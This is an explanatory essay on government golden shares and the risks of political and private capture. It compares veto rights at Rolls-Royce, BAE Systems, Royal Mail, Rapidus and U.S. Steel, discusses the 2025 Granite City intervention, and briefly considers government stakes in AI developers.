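# Who controls a government's golden share: political discretion, capture, and vetoes over AI developers

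## What is a government veto share, and what can go wrong with it?

A golden share is a share, often a single one with almost no monetary value, that gives a government the right to veto certain decisions of a company it does not own. Company documents usually call it a special share. Hult (2025), in *With his ‘golden share’ in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism*, traces the term to the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain was selling state industries to private investors but wanted to keep a say in how they ran. Other European governments kept similar rights as they privatised, and versions later appeared in China and Russia. The United States came to the practice late, when President Trump obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025 before letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy it. Britain still has golden shares in several defence companies, including Rolls-Royce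 and BAE Systems.

The rights vary a good deal between companies. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2018) lists caps on large shareholdings, limits on other shareholders' votes, the right to appoint or approve directors, and vetoes over changes of ownership or over management's strategic decisions. A government may combine several of these. For example, Oxera's *Shares in privatised companies* (2018) reports that the Dutch state could both nominate members of the supervisory board and veto strategic decisions at the telecommunications company KPN and the postal company TNT.

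### How the veto works inside a company

In an invented example, private investors own all of a company called Calder Forge except one £1 special share, which belongs to the industry minister. Calder's articles of association (the rules that bind a company, its directors and its shareholders) require the minister's written consent to close a plant, move the head office abroad, or sell more than a quarter of the company's assets.

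The board finds that its plant at Eastmoor loses £20 million a year and votes to close it. That vote would settle most decisions, but this one also needs the minister's consent, so the company has to write to her and wait. She can approve the closure outright or on terms, for instance that Calder moves the Eastmoor apprentices to another site. If she refuses, the plant stays open even when every other shareholder wants it shut, and directors who closed it anyway would break the company's own rules and could face a court order.

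This kind of veto only lets the minister block decisions. She cannot choose Calder's suppliers or order it to build a new plant. But the conditions for her consent can reach further than the list does, because a board that badly needs consent may offer things the articles don't mention. Refusing also costs the minister nothing, since her share is worth £1 before and after, while the ordinary shareholders bear the whole cost of £20 million a year.

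The real documents are longer but work in much the same way. Under Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* (2022), the special share is one non-voting share of £1. Its holder may attend and speak at shareholders' meetings, but has no claim on the company's money beyond the £1. The board needs the holder's prior written consent to sell the whole or a material part of the group, and the same applies to the business that makes nuclear propulsion units for submarines. "Material" means roughly a quarter or more by net assets or average profits. Connected sales count together, so the company cannot avoid the threshold by selling in smaller pieces. Rolls-Royce also needs consent to wind itself up voluntarily, or to change the articles that deal with British control and the nationality of directors.

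The clause on sales sets no grounds for a refusal, no deadline and no duty to give reasons. The same article has a stricter procedure for a much smaller matter. When Rolls-Royce wants to change a definition in its articles, the holder has 20 business days to say whether the change harms its rights, and must form that opinion reasonably and in good faith. If the holder stays silent, the company may proceed. The drafters therefore knew how to write a deadline and a standard of conduct, but they applied neither to sales, the decision that matters most.

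BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025) give the minister a share with narrower powers. It mainly lets the minister stop the company from changing certain articles, such as those on foreign interests in its shares and the citizenship of directors. The special-share clause contains no veto over the sale of a division.

### Vetoes, stakes and regulation

Governments have other ways to influence a company, and public debate often confuses them with the golden share. The table shows how four of them would apply to Calder's plan to close Eastmoor.

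| Instrument | What the government has | Effect on the plan to close Eastmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Golden share | A veto over listed decisions, with no real claim on profits | The plant stays open if the government refuses consent |
| Equity stake of 5 percent | A twentieth of any dividends and, if the shares carry votes, of the votes | None by itself; the government bears £1 million of the £20 million annual loss |
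| Blocking minority | Enough votes to defeat a resolution that needs a supermajority | None, unless the closure has to go to a shareholder vote of that kind |
| Regulatory power | Authority under a statute, over every company within its scope | Depends on the statute: a law on plant closures might stop the plan, a law on takeovers would not |

An equity stake is ordinary ownership. In 2025 the U.S. government acquired about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, and Intel described the investment as passive, with no board seat or special governance rights, according to The Western Journal's *Government-Owned Capitalism*. A golden share is nearly the reverse. At U.S. Steel, the government gets consultation and a veto over certain major decisions while ownership stays in private hands, as Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, explained in WBUR's *The power of the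 golden share*.

A blocking minority also gives a veto, but the government has to buy it. If a resolution needs three-quarters of the votes, anyone with just over a quarter can defeat it. In 2015 the French state spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent. With the help of a law that gave long-term shareholders double votes, it then defeated a resolution that Renault's board supported. This is better described as a blocking minority than a golden share, since the state won with votes attached to ordinary shares, though R Street, a U.S. think tank that opposes government stakes in companies, presents it as a golden share.

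A regulator acts under a statute that covers all companies of a certain kind, whereas a golden share binds one company, usually through that company's own articles. Chambers' *Do golden shares really protect control* argues that the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers intervene in sensitive transactions, makes golden shares redundant in most circumstances. The argument is good for takeovers but weaker for a case like Eastmoor, where nobody is buying anything and the minister fears that production will stop.

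These distinctions matter for artificial intelligence because commentators in 2026 often call any government stake in an AI company a "golden share". R Street uses the term for partial equity stakes in general, and applies it to an offer by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to give the U.S. government 5 percent of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) describes the offer as equity in a public wealth vehicle. A 5 percent stake without special rights is not a golden share, because it cannot by itself block a decision that the other owners want. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals involving shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later) that Washington had announced by October 2026. Calling every government stake a golden share would imply that each of these deals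 includes a veto.

R Street replies that even a small holding becomes a means of control once political influence comes with it. That may well be true when the government also regulates the company and buys its products, but then the pressure comes from the regulation and the contracts, and the government could apply it without owning any shares. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) more usefully asks which forms of ownership spread the economic gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. A plain stake can do a lot for the public's share of the gains but very little for oversight, while a veto share does the opposite. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that it was unclear whether U.S. officials would want a veto over AI companies like the one they have at U.S. Steel.

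### Discretion, and the case for it

Discretion is the decision-maker's freedom to use the veto or not, within whatever criteria, reasons and review the law requires. For example, the articles leave Calder's minister free to keep Eastmoor open because it makes armour plate, or to let it close because another plant can make the same plate.

Leaving her that freedom makes sense because nobody can list every threat in advance. Lawyers who drafted Calder's articles in 1985 could not have known which of its products the army would depend on forty years later, or which foreign buyer would worry a future government. The law professor Saule Omarova relied on similar reasoning when she proposed in 2023, as Hult reports, that the U.S. government consider a golden share in systemically important banks. She wanted the public to have a say in how banks manage risks that the public may end up paying for.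 A statute could hardly name those risks before the banks had taken them.

Precise rules are also easier to avoid. A company that knows the exact threshold can arrange a sale to fall just below it, which is presumably why Rolls-Royce's articles add connected sales together. A minister with broad discretion can judge a transaction more by its effects than by its legal structure.

A veto share is also more flexible than a statute. A law that banned the closure of Eastmoor would keep the plant open after its last customer had gone, until the legislature repealed it, whereas a minister with a veto could consent to the closure. The British articles also let the board suspend or soften many of the special restrictions through regulations that the holder approves, although at Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems these regulations may not lower the permitted foreign share of the votes below 15 percent. A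 waiver can also cover a whole class of decisions. When Sri Lanka privatised its tea and rubber plantations, the companies needed the golden shareholder's agreement to sublease estate land, but Business Today's *Rights of the golden shareholder* records a policy of automatic approval for projects that the Board of Investment and the Cabinet had approved.

All of this supports letting ministers use a veto on a wide range of grounds, but it gives much less support to keeping their reasons secret. A minister can be free to act on a threat that nobody foresaw and still be required to write down what it was.

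### Two kinds of capture

A decision-maker with discretion can use a public power for something other than the public's purposes. Political capture is the use of the veto for the officeholder's own ends, such as votes, patronage (posts and favours in return for support) or favourable coverage. It would be political capture if Calder's minister kept Eastmoor open only until polling day because it lies in a marginal constituency. Private capture is the use of the veto for a company, bank, union or owner that has gained influence over the officeholder. It would be private capture if the minister blocked the sale of a Calder division so that a donor to her party could buy it cheaply.

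Real cases are seldom so clear-cut. In 2006 production of the Airbus A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule, and the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over how to divide the resulting job cuts between plants in their two countries. R Street, which recounts the episode, reports that the company's chief executive called political interference "a poison". Leaders who bargain over plants at home may well be looking for votes, but they may also think voters elected them to protect those jobs, and their negotiating does not show which.

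R Street's account of Deutsche Telekom is suggestive evidence of private capture. The German state kept a large stake in the company after privatisation, and the company lobbied for rules that protected its old copper network from competitors, while broadband in Germany fell behind. But rivals without a state shareholder lobby too, and R Street uses the story to argue against government ownership. Both governments were also acting as part-owners or regulators, not as holders of a golden share, so the two cases are better evidence about motives than about golden shares themselves.

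Capture is hard to prove because an honest refusal and a captured one can look identical. In both cases, the minister refuses consent to close Eastmoor. A veto can also be used informally, when the prospect of a refusal changes the company's course and there is no recorded decision to examine. For example, if an official telephones Calder's chairman to say that a request would be unwelcome, the board may drop its plan without sending the letter.

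### Why the decision-maker matters as much as the list

Suppose that Calder's three reserved decisions stay the same and only the holder, the person or body that has the veto, changes. A minister who faces re-election will see the closure of Eastmoor differently from a defence official who has to find armour plate for the army. An agency with its own statute and a duty to publish reasons might reach the same decision as either of them, but it would leave a record that others could challenge. Moving the share away from politicians changes which kind of capture is more likely but does not remove the risk, since an agency that deals with the same few companies for years can come to see things their way.

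Existing golden shares differ in who may hold them. BAE Systems' articles reserve the share for the Secretary of State for Business and Trade, any successor to that office, or a nominee. Rolls-Royce's articles allow any minister, or anyone acting on behalf of the Crown, to hold it. In both companies the power belongs to the state and passes to the next government with the office. Mallesons' *Back to the future* describes the U.S. Steel share, by contrast, as held personally by President Trump until he leaves office, when it will pass to the Treasury and Commerce Departments. On that description, the veto will change hands while the list of decisions it covers stays the same, so a company trying to predict whether it may close a plant would need to know who will hold the share at the time.

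## Who decides when a government uses its golden share?

One minister decides at BAE Systems and Royal Mail, and the president decides at U.S. Steel. Japan has given its golden share in the chipmaker Rapidus to a government agency, which needs the industry minister's consent to use it. A cabinet may also decide, or a foundation with ties to the state may hold the share. These arrangements differ in how many people have to agree and how much they have to write down.

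### A single minister

One minister can decide a lot through the government's special share in BAE. On 26 March 2002, BAE Systems (2002) announced that the Secretary of State for Trade and Industry, as holder of the share, had agreed to let the company drop its 49.5 percent limit on total foreign ownership. She kept the 15 percent limit on any single foreign shareholder, or group acting together, but gave up the government's right to appoint a director. BAE's shareholders still had to vote on the new wording, and BAE Systems' articles record an amendment on 3 May 2002. Today's special-share clause does not require the minister to consult the cabinet or Parliament, or to give reasons.

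The minister can also end the veto by writing to BAE to have the company buy the share back for £1 or turn it into an ordinary voting share. The clause requires nobody else in government to agree, and later ministers could not simply take the veto back. A captured minister could therefore help a friendly company by giving up the veto as well as by using it.

The British government obtained a golden share in Royal Mail when the Czech company EP Group bought Royal Mail's parent company in 2025. Under EP Group's *Deed of Undertaking* (2024), Royal Mail needs written consent to move its headquarters or centre of operations out of the UK, to reorganise in order to move its tax residence abroad, or to change the terms of the share. The share went to the Secretary of State for Business and Trade and can pass only to a successor authority. Its terms set no criteria or deadline for the decision and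 do not require reasons.

This veto gives the minister no say over a sale of Royal Mail, though some press reports overstated it. City AM's *‘Czech Sphinx’ Royal Mail takeover signed off by government and unions* described it as covering any change in the company's ownership. The UK government's summary of the undertakings confirms that EP Group separately promised to keep control of Royal Mail for three years and to notify the minister before it signs a sale of a controlling stake. The minister could use the share to stop Royal Mail from moving its headquarters to Prague, but after the three years would need another power to block a sale to a buyer the government distrusts.

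Royal Mail can also escape the veto and buy back the share if its board decides, reasonably and after independent advice, that new UK taxes treat the company unfairly compared with its competitors and seriously harm it financially. The minister has no formal part in that decision, though the English courts could hear a dispute about it.

The government was fairly open about creating the share. Hansard's *Monday 16th December 2024* (2024) records Justin Madders, a business minister, telling the House of Commons about the undertakings. EP Group must also report on its compliance every year for five years and, if the department asks, pay for an outside monitor. But these duties all fall on the company, and the deed does not require the minister to tell Parliament about a refusal. EP Group also needs the minister's written approval to publish information directly relating to the deed, unless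 a law, regulator or stock exchange requires it. A company that thought a refusal was improper might therefore need the minister's permission to explain the dispute in public.

### An agency that answers to a ministry

Rapidus, which aims to start mass-producing advanced chips by early 2028, depends heavily on public money. Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) puts the government's investment at ¥250 billion by June 2026. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which comes under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), holds the golden share in Rapidus. When the ministry first announced the scheme, The Japan Times reported that companies would draft the terms of their own golden shares and the ministry would screen them.

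The terms for Rapidus are much more detailed than the British ones. *選定事業者の選定に係る答申について* (2025), the formal opinion on the company's plan by METI's advisory Industrial Structure Council, lists 13 reserved decisions. They include dissolving the company, issuing shares, merging, and selling or licensing core technology where that could seriously affect the business. METI's *指摘事項等*, which sets conditions for the investment, repeats the list and names IPA as the holder of the golden share. The council left out decisions it thought harmless. For example, IPA can veto the appointment of a director only when a private shareholder has at least 5 percent of the votes, because the council saw little danger of an unwelcome change of course below that level.

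IPA's operating rules, *情報処理の促進に関する法律第 47 条第１項第 13 号及び第 15 号に係る出資等業務基準* (2025), require it to consult the industry minister and obtain consent each time it uses its rights as a shareholder. Under the same rules, IPA should in principle respect the company's business judgement, while keeping in mind the policy of building a Japanese base for advanced chips. The rules set no deadline and impose no duty to publish reasons.

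The council was far more precise about IPA's ordinary votes than about its veto. Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* reports that the state normally has 11.5 percent of the votes, and up to 40 percent if the company's management worsens. The council would allow that increase only if Rapidus is likely to become insolvent, a main executive cannot work for a long period, or the company has committed fraud or a serious breach of law or contract. Even then, IPA must first consult Rapidus and find that this has not helped. For the veto, the council gave only broad aims, such as economic security, and called on the government and IPA to set and publish criteria. METI's April 2026 progress report, *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について*, covers chip development, hiring and funding but does not mention the veto or any criteria for it.

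IPA also differs from the British ministers because it has money at stake. A minister with a £1 share loses no money by refusing consent, whereas a refusal that drove investors away from Rapidus would reduce the value of IPA's own holding. That should discourage careless refusals, but it can also create a conflict. The council wants IPA to protect core technology and to recover as much public money as possible, and IPA would have to choose between these aims if a foreign company offered a very high price for the technology.

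### Cabinets, foundations and presidents

None of these British or Japanese shares belongs to a cabinet. Portugal's government blocked the sale of the mobile operator Vivo in 2010. Cabinet control was milder at Sri Lanka's plantation companies, where the holder's consent to some projects followed automatically once the Cabinet and the Board of Investment had approved them. If Calder Forge's articles required a cabinet decision on closing Eastmoor, the defence minister could explain the army's need for armour plate and the finance minister could ask who would bear the loss of £20 million a year. The discussion would test the industry minister's reasons before she refused. But ministers might trade favours, with one supporting the refusal in return for help with a factory elsewhere. Cabinets usually keep their papers confidential for years, so outsiders might learn less from a cabinet decision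 than from one minister's published letter.

A foundation can put some distance between the share and the government, at least on paper. In 2019 the Russian internet company Yandex gave its golden share to the Public Interest Foundation, which could temporarily replace the company's management. Hult reports that outside observers saw the foundation as a proxy for the government. State-backed entities hold comparable shares in Chinese internet companies. Identifying who decides in such cases requires knowing who appoints the foundation's board or runs the state-backed entity, which may not be clear from the share itself.

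According to S&P Global (2025), the U.S. government holds U.S. Steel's golden share, but the company's charter requires the written consent of President Trump or his designee while he is in office. At other times, it requires the consent of the Treasury and Commerce Departments.

The table compares the holders. The cabinet row uses the invented Calder company.

| Holder and company | Who signs | Who else must be consulted | Criteria and deadline | Duty to publish reasons | Who can overrule | When the officeholder changes |
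|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister, BAE Systems | Business and Trade Secretary, or a nominee | Nobody named | None | None | Nobody named | The successor takes over |
| Minister, Royal Mail | Business and Trade Secretary | Nobody named | None | None | Nobody named, but the board can escape the veto after an unfair tax change | The successor takes over |
| Agency, Rapidus | IPA | The industry minister, who must consent each time | A general standard; no deadline | None in IPA's rules | The minister, by withholding consent | IPA keeps the share and the new minister takes over the power to consent |
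| Cabinet, Calder | The industry minister, once the cabinet agrees | The rest of the cabinet | Only if the articles set them | Only if the articles impose one | A later cabinet | The new cabinet decides |
| Foundation, Yandex | The foundation | Depends on its charter | Depends on its charter | Depends on its charter | Formally its board; in practice perhaps the government | The foundation keeps the share |
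| President, U.S. Steel | Trump or his designee | Nobody, in S&P Global's account | None reported | None reported | No official above him | Treasury and Commerce take over |

Some British golden shares can move between departments. The Post Office (2020) articles let the Secretary of State transfer the special share to the Treasury, another minister or any other authorised person. A prime minister who disliked one minister's view of the Post Office could therefore give the decision to another minister without dismissing anyone.

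### What changes when more people must agree

One person can decide in an afternoon, while an agency that needs a minister's consent has to prepare a request and wait for the answer. But none of the British or Japanese terms sets a deadline, so a minister who did not want to decide could leave a letter unanswered for months. At Calder, that would keep Eastmoor open just as a refusal would. A cabinet that could not agree would have the same effect, so a larger group may block more decisions without meaning to.

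It also matters whether the extra people must agree to a refusal or to an approval. If Calder's minister can refuse consent only when the finance minister also signs the refusal, the finance minister protects the company from a bad refusal. If Calder instead needs both ministers to approve the closure, either of them can stop it. U.S. Steel may face this situation after Trump leaves office, if the charter requires both Treasury and Commerce to approve a request. IPA's rules seem to have a similar effect, because IPA needs the minister's consent for every use of its rights, which presumably includes approving a decision as well as refusing it.

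A decision that involves more people usually leaves more written records. IPA has to make its case to the minister each time, and an auditor could later compare that request with the decision. A president or minister who decides alone may have advice from officials on file, but the terms of the share do not require it. The record helps guard against capture only if someone outside the government can eventually read it. The council wants IPA and the ministry to report on Rapidus to an expert subcommittee at least every three months, but it also asks them to protect the company's business secrets, so the public may see only part of what they report.

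An agency faces less electoral pressure than a minister, though IPA's need for ministerial consent brings that pressure back. Which decisions are reserved affects the pressure as much as who holds the share. e15's *Křetínský vysílá své lidi řešit krizi v britské Royal Mail* reports that in early October 2026 Royal Mail was planning to cut about 2,500 jobs by the end of 2027. The golden share gives the minister no say over job cuts, and the postal union was taking its complaints about staffing to EP Group, the owner. Calder's minister could not refer the workers at Eastmoor to the owners in the same way, because everyone would know that she could keep the plant open.

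### Are ministers an independent check?

Requiring a minister's signature gives a company little protection from a head of government who wants to misuse the veto and can dismiss the minister. BAE's special-share clause does not mention the prime minister, who therefore cannot sign a refusal unless the minister makes the prime minister a nominee. But British and Japanese prime ministers can dismiss their ministers, just as a U.S. president can dismiss the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. If Calder's minister would not keep Eastmoor open until polling day, the prime minister could replace her and have her successor sign the refusal the same day.

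Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who once worked on CFIUS reviews (the U.S. government's examination of foreign acquisitions), makes a similar point about U.S. Steel. He told S&P Global that Trump's personal role is unique, but that one could argue it makes little difference, since the CFIUS agencies report to the president anyway. He is probably right that the leader would win an open disagreement. Requiring a minister's signature still constrains the leader, because dismissing a minister takes effort and attracts attention. Journalists would ask why she had gone, and she could tell them. This is a real obstacle for a weak prime minister, but a small one for a leader with a secure majority. A leader who appoints only loyal ministers avoids it completely, because the disagreement that would lead to a dismissal never arises.

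A minister is a stronger check when the head of government can't dismiss them without serious political damage. In a coalition, for example, dismissing the leader of a partner party could bring down the government. An agency whose head has a fixed term may be similarly hard to override, but the fixed term offers little protection if the agency also needs a minister's consent for each decision, as IPA does.

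### Is one visible leader easier to hold to account?

Some would instead prefer a single elected leader because voters know whom to blame. If Trump refuses to let U.S. Steel close a mill, he is clearly responsible, whereas each member of a nine-person committee could blame the other eight, and voters may have chosen none of them. An elected leader also has a better claim than an appointed official to decide how much a country should pay to keep a steel plant.

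This is a good argument against hiding decisions in a committee, but it works only if voters know that the leader used the veto. They may never hear about a phone call that persuades a board to drop its plan. Elections also come years apart and involve many issues, so few people outside the steel towns would base their vote on a single refusal. A president in his second term, like Trump, also cannot run again.

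Voters are also more likely to punish some kinds of capture than others. They may well turn against a leader who blocked a sale to help a donor, if the story comes out. They are less likely to punish political capture, because it often gives them what they want. If Calder's minister keeps Eastmoor open to win a marginal seat, the people who benefit live there and will remember it, while the £20 million loss falls on shareholders across the country, most of whom vote elsewhere.

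A decision can involve more than one person and still be visible to voters. Calder's articles could require the industry minister to get an independent agency's opinion before every refusal, then sign the refusal in her own name and publish her reasons. Voters would know whom to blame and could see whether she had ignored the agency's advice.

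## What has the U.S. president done with his share in U.S. Steel?

In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced it would halt production at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan about two weeks later, after a call from the Commerce Secretary. The White House says it blocked the halt under the agreement that created the golden share, but the company's chief executive says the president did not veto anything. Both accounts can be nearly right because of how the company's charter is worded.

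### What the president can veto

The golden share is a single share of Class G preferred stock. It came out of a national security review of Nippon Steel's takeover of U.S. Steel. U.S. Steel's *Form 8-K* (2025) announced the agreement that ended the review in June 2025. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the consent clause from the charter that U.S. Steel filed around the time of the takeover. The clause requires the company to get written consent for the following decisions.

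| Decision that needs consent | Time limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Changing the charter | Changes that the security agreement provides for |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the U.S. | None |
| Reducing or delaying the promised investments | Depends on the company receiving its permits |
| Closing, idling or selling Granite City | Until 18 June 2027; "Temporary Idling" and events outside the company's control are exempt |
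| Closing, idling or selling any other plant | Until 18 June 2035, with the same exemptions |
| Departing from the Treasury and Commerce Departments' recommendations on trade actions | None |
| Making a material acquisition of a U.S. business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers | None |
| Selling steel at an average spot price below 85 percent of a market index over six months | None |
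| Taking direct financial help from the Japanese government | Commercial loans from state lenders, and aid for research in Japan |
| Cutting employees' base salary | Until 18 June 2030 |
| Making material changes to how it sources raw materials and steel in the U.S. | Changes intended to benefit the company, its operations or its customers |

This list covers more of a company's daily business decisions than the British lists do. For example, if the index price of a product averaged $800 a ton over six months, U.S. Steel would need consent to sell it for less than $680 on average. That would stop Nippon Steel from using the company to undercut other American steelmakers, but steel buyers would lose the lower prices.

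Some of the vetoes are weaker than they look. The exception to the sourcing veto covers almost any change a sensible board would make, since few boards intend to harm their own company. The pay veto covers only cuts to employees' base salary, not executive pay, as Techdirt's summary says. The veto over plant closures protects Granite City only through 18 June 2027, and the other plants for eight more years.

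If U.S. Steel acts without consent, the act is void under the charter, so a buyer of one of its plants might not own the plant. The clause sets no criteria or deadline for the decision and does not require reasons. The security agreement might include such terms, but the government and the companies have not published all of it, according to Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have*. The article also lists a veto over moving production or jobs abroad, which is not in the charter's consent clause and may come from the unpublished part of the agreement.

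### Whose consent the company needs

Trump or his designee must give the consent while "Donald J. Trump is serving as President", and the Treasury and Commerce Departments must give it at any other time. Because the clause names Trump personally, a vice president who replaced him mid-term would not inherit this power.

The White House gave a different account when the Associated Press asked why the power would go to the two departments under later presidents. It said the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is". The companies' summary, carried by TipRanks, also refers to "the president of the United States, or his designee" without naming anyone. Trump was vaguer, describing it as a share "which I control, or a president controls", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Says US Government Will Get ‘Golden Share’ in US Steel* (2025).

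The charter, which binds the company, contradicts the White House's account. Trump can sign alone, but a later president would need the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to act, though the president could direct them to do so. Changing the charter also requires consent, so while Trump is in office the company generally cannot remove his name without approval from him or his designee.

Trump wrote on 20 November 2025 that he holds the golden share, although the companies had announced that it would go to the U.S. government. The Federal Register published his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) five days later. In it, he named William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary of Commerce for International Trade, as his designee. He also used the share's right to appoint one director, choosing David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator.

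Each man's appointment lasts as long as he works for the U.S. government, unless Trump directs otherwise. The letter does not tie the appointments to their current jobs, so Kimmitt could move to another department and remain the designee. Kimmitt's power to consent should end when Trump leaves office, because the charter then requires the two departments to sign. The letter is less clear about whether Shapiro would have to give up his seat at the same time.

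Trump can still make the decision himself after naming a designee, because either signature is valid under the charter. If Kimmitt refused to let U.S. Steel close a plant, the company could ask Trump. Kimmitt also works under Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, who has spoken publicly for the government about the share.

The companies called the government's board member an "independent director". Shapiro may well be independent of Nippon Steel, but he is a government lawyer whom Trump can remove. CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"* reported in June 2026 that a board member reports directly to Lutnick and Shapiro, which is odd because Shapiro is the director Trump appointed. Either way, the Commerce Department has a source on the board and can learn of a planned closure before the company asks for consent.

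### What happened at Granite City

In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told about 800 workers that Granite City would stop processing steel slabs in November. SteelOrbis' *US Steel decides to keep Granite City Works operating* reported that U.S. Steel would move the work to its plant in Gary, Indiana, and continue processing slabs at its Mon Valley plants in Pennsylvania. The company intended to keep paying the Granite City workers.

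Lutnick heard about the plan and telephoned David Burritt, U.S. Steel's chief executive. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, reported that Lutnick said he would not let the plant stop and that Trump would use the golden share. On 19 September the company reversed its decision and promised to supply slabs to Granite City "indefinitely" (AIST, *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown*, 2025). U.S. Steel said that its goal had been to "maintain flexibility" and that it was pleased to have found a solution (The Japan Times, 2025). It did not say whether government pressure had caused the reversal (SupplyChainBrain, 2025).

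On 22 September, the White House said openly that it had intervened under the security agreement to block the halt, and that Lutnick had delivered the message that Trump would exercise his power, according to the Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision* (2025). A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, then treated the episode as a veto that the administration exercised and the company obeyed.

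Burritt denied this in January 2026 in CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. He said the president had not vetoed the company's decision, and that U.S. Steel had recently restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because customers wanted more steel. He accepted that the company would need approval to close a plant in future. In April he told Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026) that the share was "fantastic" and had not changed the company's strategy.

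Lutnick's account had also changed by June 2026. When a reporter asked whether the government had used the share in its first year, or had indirectly influenced the company's decisions, he answered, "A little bit." He then indicated that the government had not needed to use it because the two sides largely agreed. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim the previous September that it had blocked the company's decision.

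Each side had a motive for its version. The White House could take credit for 800 jobs, while Burritt had to reassure Nippon Steel and his customers that he still ran the company. The timing supports the White House on the main point. U.S. Steel changed course within days of a call that the government confirmed, so the call very probably affected the decision. The extra demand Burritt described may explain why the company later restarted the furnace, but it does not explain the September reversal.

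It is debatable whether this counts as a veto. These accounts describe a telephone call and a reversal, but they do not mention a written request for consent or a signed refusal. If U.S. Steel never asked for consent, Burritt could truthfully say that Trump had not vetoed anything. The White House could reply that the company dropped its plan because it expected a refusal, which would be an informal use of the veto.

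It is also hard to say who gained overall. The 800 workers kept their work, and the plant was still running when demand rose. But steelworkers in Gary would otherwise have processed the slabs, and the company lost whatever it had hoped to save by moving the work there. Neither the government nor the company has published an estimate that would allow a comparison.

### Why a telephone call leaves so little to review

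The charter requires written consent but has no rule about written refusals. If Trump agrees to a closure, he or Kimmitt has to sign something. If he disagrees, he can leave it unsigned, and the company has to keep the plant open. So even a company that follows the procedure exactly might have no document recording a refusal, and such a document is even less likely if the objection comes by telephone before the company has asked for consent.

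The charter requires consent to "idle" the Granite City plant but exempts a "Temporary Idling". U.S. Steel planned to stop processing slabs there while still paying the workers, so it might have argued that the exemption applied. The government might have replied that a halt with no restart date was an ordinary idling. A written request would have raised this question, but the call resolved the matter without anyone having to say publicly what the words mean. U.S. Steel could face the same uncertainty at another plant.

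A signed refusal would have shown who made the decision, but the call did not. The November letter, which came two months later, named someone other than Lutnick as the designee. Trump may have told Lutnick to make the call, or Lutnick may have acted first and expected Trump to support him.

The call also left no public statement of reasons. Trump wrote in his November letter that national security depends on the company's production in the United States. Lutnick said in June that the government was involved only because it cared about American steelworkers and the growth of American steel. A president can reasonably value all of these, but they would not always lead to the same decision. If the armed forces could get the same steel from Gary, the defence argument for keeping the slabs at Granite City would be weak, but the argument for protecting the town's jobs would not change. Without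 written reasons, an auditor or a congressional committee cannot tell whether the decision was based on one of these considerations or on a wish for votes, or which consideration was decisive.

Lutnick has since described informal contact as the normal way to settle disagreements. If U.S. Steel considers cuts, he said, officials are "in the mix" and talk to the company about growing instead. Burritt can call Lutnick or have a 30-second conversation with Trump. Lutnick called this approach "noses in, fingers out", meaning the government watches closely but lets the company run its business. When a reporter asked whether officials had encouraged the company to reopen its tin mill at Gary, he left the details to Burritt.

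Outsiders know about the government's intervention at Granite City only because U.S. Steel had already notified 800 workers. If the government had spoken to the company earlier, outsiders would have had nothing to report, so a count of known interventions could be far too low.

Some of the pressure on Burritt would have existed without the golden share. Officials also call companies in which the government has no share, and U.S. Steel had other reasons to listen. Burritt has called Trump's steel tariffs a "game changer", and Lutnick's department enforces them. When Trump approved the takeover in *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025), he also reserved the power to issue further orders about the company. The share made the threat more specific, because Lutnick could point to a clause that covered the plant by name.

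### The union talks of 2026

U.S. Steel's contract with the United Steelworkers expired on 1 September 2026, two months before the midterm elections. Spotlight PA (2025) had pointed out in June 2025 that if Trump controlled the company as fully as he claimed, he might end up negotiating steelworkers' pay and benefits just before the elections. Noah (2026) argued in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, that the share had put Trump in a difficult position.

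The charter gives the president only limited power over pay. U.S. Steel needs his consent to cut base salaries before June 2030, but not to refuse a raise or change health benefits. The veto matters more for job security, because the company cannot close plants or reduce its promised investment without his consent. In Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg Law, Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, said that this gave the union leverage over matters that are usually hard to bargain about. But he called the share a "wild card" under a president who does not define himself by support for unions.

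The same article described two drawbacks for the workers. The veto does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to its non-union plants, which was one of the union's main fears about the takeover. The company also has reason to be careful about promising higher wages, because it may need permission to change its plans in a downturn. Lee Howard Adler, a labour professor at Cornell, expected this to slow the talks.

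In July U.S. Steel had offered a five-year contract with an 18 percent wage increase. The old contract expired before the two sides settled, so they extended it and the workers stayed on the job. They still had no deal when the elections were held on 3 November. Cleveland-Cliffs, a rival in which the government has no golden share, settled first. Its agreement raised base wages by more than 18 percent and committed the company to improving its plants, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Cleveland-Cliffs, United Steelworkers reach agreement on labor contracts* (2026).

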